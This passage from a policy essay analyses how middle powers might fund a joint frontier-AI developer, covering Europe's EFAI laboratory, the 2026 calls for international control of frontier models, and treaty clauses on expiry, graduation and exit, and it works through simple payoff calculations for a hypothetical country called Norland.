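| Item | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | 275–300 |
| Payments to voters, industries and host regions | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Rented and repurposed compute before the data centres open | 25 |
| Buying existing AI companies' teams and technology | 25 |
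| Energy and grid improvements | 13 |
| Access to foreign AI coding agents | 3 |
| Total | 486–511 |

Leicht's estimate differs from the Oxford figures mostly because the two cover different things. Abecassis and colleagues price one run and one cluster, while Leicht prices an attempt to match a major American developer, with about 3 million Blackwell-class chips. He says his hardware numbers could be off by a lot, but he is fairly confident about their order of magnitude.

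His likely founding members are the EU, Canada and Australia. He doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, because they depend on American security guarantees. Other middle powers could pay for guaranteed access one level below the members', without full voting rights. India and the Gulf states are not on his list, so they might have to choose between two kinds of lower status.

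Suppose ten countries, including Norland, split the $500 billion equally. Norland would pay 50, in billions, whether or not it ever lost access to foreign models. It has a 10% chance of needing a frontier model worth 200, so the project's value as insurance is:

0.1 × 200 = 20

For Norland to break even, its ownership stake and everyday use of the model would have to be worth another 30. If the project had only a 50% chance of reaching the frontier, the insurance would be worth 10, and the stake and everyday use would have to be worth 40. Leicht expects governments to own a valuable company if the project succeeds, but for a country that wanted only protection against a cut-off, this would be an expensive way to get it.

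Leicht says readers may treat his essay as a plan or as a demonstration of why the plan would never work. He predicts that "in the real world, none of this will happen".

### Europe's joint laboratory

On 2 December 2026 Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland announced a much smaller project, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which will combine public compute with private investment, according to the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that it should begin work in the second quarter of 2027.

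The governments are considering providing 100 million chip-hours a year for five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*. If every chip were an H100 running at 40% of its peak speed, this would amount to:

100,000,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 1.4 × 10^26 operations a year

That is less than a third of the compute for Grok 4, even if the laboratory used a whole year's allowance on one model. Its directors will instead divide the hours among projects on simulation, scientific research and models of the physical world. Private partners, including the American chipmaker AMD, have committed €800 million over five years, partly in computing time and engineering help. The Élysée puts the total for the initial phase at more than €1 billion, so Leicht's project would cost several hundred times as much.

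EFAI resembles the Oxford plan more in structure than in budget. A consortium of states will own the laboratory, a non-profit company that recruits the researchers and chooses their projects. Other countries can join the consortium. The founders have not yet settled how they will license models and weights, a question Abecassis and colleagues also left open. A country that gave up its own programme in return for a place in EFAI would get research cooperation but no replacement for access to a frontier model.

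### Speed, control and American retaliation

A joint project might arrive too late to be useful. Leicht thinks a fully funded one could deploy a frontier model within about two years of its launch, but the governments would first have to agree on money, leaders and sites. *Frontier AI Initiative*, from the policy group CFG, described a French, German and European Commission project due to start in early 2026. It is unclear whether EFAI is the same project under a new name. If so, the project will start more than a year late and with far less money than a frontier developer needs.

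Giving every member a veto would slow the project further, but without vetoes Norland would have only one vote in ten on questions such as who gets the model during a shortage. Abecassis and colleagues expect members' differing interests to make it harder to withhold a model from everyone. That would protect Norland against a general ban, but not if the other nine members agreed to exclude it. Britain's experience with Galileo suggests that Norland should ask for a copy of the weights and a right to updates.

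Leicht wants members to lose their initial investment if they withdraw early, because the United States could otherwise tempt them away one at a time with data centres or exemptions from export controls. The penalty would help to keep the project together, but it would also make it harder for a government that regretted joining to leave.

The United States might also refuse to sell chips to the project. Leicht proposes a "coercion shield", in which members would respond by restricting supplies of chipmaking machines and raw materials, and of memory chips if East Asian countries joined. He hopes Nvidia would lobby Washington to avoid such a dispute. He calls this approach highly risky because it would use up leverage that the same countries could have used to secure guaranteed access. If the project were part of a treaty, the United States could promise to supply it with chips, but in a crisis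 that promise would be as doubtful as the promises of access that the project was meant to replace.

### The September call for control

During the UN General Assembly on 21 September 2026, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a statement on frontier models, published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The signatories want companies to test models before release and give qualified outsiders enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross "capability thresholds".

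The text does not divide countries into developers and deployers. The leaders ask for stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI", and for scientific expertise and trusted evaluation in every region. A deployer-only treaty could meet the request about benefits, at least on paper, but would make the gap in AI development permanent.

The statement is not binding and does not define the thresholds, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out. It also does not call outright for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. It is therefore evidence that governments want rules for developers, but not that they have agreed to limit training.

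Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries and the EU were the first to sign, including the UAE's foreign minister and Kenya's president. The United States and China did not sign. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) reports that India, Japan, South Korea and Britain did not sign either, and Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reports that France was also absent.

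France and Japan later signed a related declaration, which President Macron organised in November. The table uses the first list for the September call and the list in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) for the declaration.

| Country | September call | Paris declaration |
|---|---|---|
| India | No | No |
| UAE | Yes | No |
| Saudi Arabia | No | No |
| France | No | Yes |
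| Japan | No | Yes |
| Kenya | Yes | No |

Both texts stayed open for further support, so some of these entries may have changed. An early report in Al Bayan omitted Japan from the Paris signatories, but the Dutch list includes it.

In Paris, companies as well as governments accepted commitments. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral promised to disclose known risks and to be able to shut models down, including during training, which put a French developer under the same terms as its American competitors. But the US government did not sign, and Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) found no timetable or penalties in the French announcement. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacked teeth.

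Agreeing on stricter rules will be slow. Japan's prime minister said after the Paris meeting that countries could take different approaches to monitoring models. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, Matthias Spielkamp of the Berlin group AlgorithmWatch objects that a worldwide agreement would take years, during which companies could carry on as before. He would rather see the EU and the United States enforce existing laws and threaten executives with prison.

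Norway's prime minister compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The comparison may not persuade India, since an AI agency that inspected Indian data centres but not American ones would repeat the arrangement India rejected in 1968, when it refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

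### Why equal limits may be easier to accept

A training ban that applies to everyone can restrict Norland more than a deployer-only treaty and still be a better deal for it. If only Norland stops training, foreign models keep improving, and the open-weight copy it keeps for emergencies falls further behind them each month. A universal ban would stop that gap from growing. It would also make Norland safer from dangerous new models, which American and Chinese companies could otherwise keep developing.

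A general freeze could change the value of Norland's option to develop a frontier model. In the earlier calculation, developing the model costs 100 and brings benefits of 200 if Norland needs it. Suppose that under a freeze, Norland's reserve copy stayed close enough to foreign models to cut the extra benefit of developing a new one to 90. Norland would then have no reason to spend the 100, so it would lose nothing by giving up the option.

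Equal limits also give the developer states a reason to write reasonable rules, because lowering the threshold would hurt American and Chinese companies first. Under a deployer-only treaty, an unnecessarily strict threshold would harm only the deployers.

The effect of a common limit depends on its level. A very low one, like the MIRI draft's, would preserve existing leads. A limit of 10^27 operations would let Norland catch up in compute, since its 200,000 chips could complete a run of that size in about 145 days in 2030. But several other countries could do the same, so a limit high enough to let followers catch up would produce more frontier developers. That might be unacceptable to someone who supports the treaty for safety reasons.

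The hardest part would be getting the United States and China to agree. Under another proposal, middle powers would first agree among themselves to ban superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) and then seek wider support. They would give up very little, because none of them is close to building it. For the same reason, their ban would do little to reduce the danger unless it changed what the developer states did.

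If the coalition included the Netherlands and Japan, it could put some pressure on American developers by withholding chipmaking equipment. But if it cut off that equipment to stop American development, it could no longer use the threat of a cutoff to protect purchases of American chips for a joint project.

A ban on superintelligence alone would not make members deployer-only, because they could still train ordinary frontier models. Inspectors would need a measurable proxy for superintelligence, probably compute, and a low threshold could unintentionally limit members to deployer-only status. Members could protect themselves by agreeing that their duties would begin only once the United States and China joined, but those duties might then never begin. The nuclear test ban treaty can't take effect until 44 named states ratify it, and some still have not, 30 years after it opened for signature.

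### Expiry and review

If the developer states won't accept equal limits, they might accept an end date. Suppose the promised benefit of 8 and Norland's net loss of 5 are spread evenly over 20 years. Each decade then offers 4 and costs 2.5. Norland thinks there is a 50% chance that the developer states are reliable and will always keep their promise, and a 50% chance that they never will. A permanent treaty is worth:

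0.5 × 8 − 5 = −1

With a ten-year term, Norland could see how the developer states behaved and renew only if they had kept their word:

0.5 × 4 − 2.5 + 0.5 × (4 − 2.5) = 0.25

The expiry date makes a bad bargain slightly worthwhile because it lets Norland act on what it has learned. But if its researchers had left and rebuilding the team cost more than 0.5, the gain would disappear. The clause therefore works best alongside a threshold high enough for deployers to keep training useful models. Norland would also learn little from ten calm years about how the developer states would behave in a crisis.

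The drawback for the treaty is that restraint could collapse on a known date. Governments would buy chips in the last few years, and if ten of them reached the end of the term with 200,000 chips each, all ten could start large training runs in the same month. Developer states might also become less generous as the date approached, unless they wanted a renewal.

A review conference would preserve less of the option, and the amount would depend on the rule for handling disagreement. Deployers could demand better terms at each review if the restriction ended unless most of them voted to renew it. If it continued unless both developer states agreed to end it, Norland could do little more than complain at each review.

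### Graduation

Under a graduation clause, Norland would have to keep its chips and staff while it worked to meet the conditions for becoming a developer. If the chance of approval is 70% when Norland needs a model, the option is worth 7 and costs 5 to keep. Norland retains a net value of 2 instead of 5, so signing costs it 3. A promised benefit of 8 is then worthwhile if:

8p > 3, or p > 37.5%

If Norland thought its chance of approval was below 50%, it would stop paying for the option and the clause would be worthless to it. A panel with no majority of developer states, published tests and a deadline for decisions would raise the chance and make it easier to judge. Each country that graduated would weaken the treaty's restraint somewhat, but would also add a developer that had accepted inspection. The prospect of graduation could encourage more countries to prepare, since it would give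 a goal to governments that might otherwise have dropped their programmes.

### A right to train if access stops

The treaty could also release Norland if the developer states failed to provide the access they had promised. A clause might end Norland's duty not to train models once it had gone 30 days without service. The American withdrawal of June 2026 lasted 19 days for foreign users of Fable, so it wouldn't have triggered this clause. A shorter period would protect Norland better, but a technical fault or a brief investigation could then end the restriction.

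The clause would restore Norland's right to train models but would not supply the chips to do it, and the dispute that ended Norland's access might also stop its chip deliveries. The clause is therefore most useful to a country that already controls a large cluster.

The exit clause could still help everyone else by making a cut-off more damaging to the government that ordered it. A US president who wanted to keep frontier training rare would know that stopping access for a month could create new developers. But the June order affected every foreign user. If it had lasted 30 days, the clause would have released all the deployer states from their limits on development at once, possibly during an emergency over a dangerous model.

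Drafters would have to exclude suspensions that Norland caused, or Norland could misuse a model and invoke the exit clause when the supplier suspended service. They would also need a way to detect slower or weaker service, perhaps by regularly testing Norland's version against the one American customers use.

A general right to withdraw would avoid arguments about who had broken the agreement. Each country would keep almost all of its option to develop AI itself, but the treaty would restrain it only for as long as its government wished. Requiring a year's notice could be a compromise, especially if Norland could buy chips and run experiments during that year. The treaty would also have to require suppliers to unlock any chips that needed foreign approval to run.

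### Three packages tested on four countries

The table combines these terms into three packages. "Access only" is a permanent ban on frontier training in exchange for guaranteed use of foreign models. "Access with exit" adds a ten-year term, graduation and release after a long cut-off. Under "joint ownership", members give up national frontier training in exchange for votes in a shared developer and a copy of its weights. The same training limit then applies to American, Chinese and joint developers. No government has faced such an offer, so the entries are guesses based on what the four have built, signed and said.

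| Country | Access only | Access with exit | Joint ownership, equal limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Would refuse | Might accept | Might accept with full voting rights |
| UAE | Might accept | Would probably accept | Would probably refuse |
| France | Would refuse | Would probably refuse | Might accept |
| Kenya | Would probably accept | Would accept | Might accept if others paid |

According to The Tribune, India has consistently argued that AI governance must not freeze the gap in capabilities. Giving India access alone would freeze that gap. India might tolerate a ten-year term, because it has no current plan to lead at the frontier and could keep training smaller models. Its government would probably object to any graduation process that China could veto. Equal limits would answer India's complaint about rank, but a second-level place in Leicht's coalition would revive that complaint.

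The UAE has the most to gain from American access. It joined Pax Silica at the start of 2026 and held the first meeting of an AI working group with the United States in April, as The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026) reports. It accepted a permanent ban on uranium enrichment when that suited its plans, and it might accept a similar AI ban if American companies could still train models in Abu Dhabi and Saudi Arabia got no better terms. An exit clause would be worth more to the UAE than to most countries, since G42 may have a large cluster of its own. Joint ownership looks less attractive, because joining a rival developer could endanger the UAE's chip licences. Limits on American developers could reduce demand for the Abu Dhabi campus. The UAE signed the September call, so it is less likely to oppose limits outright, but the oversight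 sought in that statement would involve no comparable loss.

French leaders want both American models and their own. At the June 2026 G7 summit in France, European leaders asked Washington to share its latest systems, according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026). SecurityWeek reported that Macron, at the same meeting, called the American ban on foreign users a "strictly nationalist" reaction. On 1 December Macron wrote on X that Europeans did not want to be only consumers of other people's innovations. Access with an exit clause would still require Mistral to stay below the threshold for ten years, which its investors and the French government would resist unless the threshold were high.

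European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen has said that investment should now go where the risks of dependence are greatest, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026). EFAI makes joint ownership more plausible for France, but France would have to persuade Mistral to join the shared developer or stop competing with it. Leicht's figure of $25 billion for buying existing companies gives some idea of what that would cost.

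Kenya has no known frontier programme, so its option to build one is worth almost nothing, and even an unreliable promise of access could leave it better off. Its practical concerns would be price, local data centres and whether the models worked well in Swahili. Kenya would lose nothing by having an exit clause, which would protect a future government, but it has little bargaining power to demand one. An equal one-tenth share of Leicht's project would cost $50 billion, more than a third of Kenya's annual economic output. Kenya could join only if its partners accepted a much smaller contribution, such as data or researchers, and they might then offer it access without a vote.
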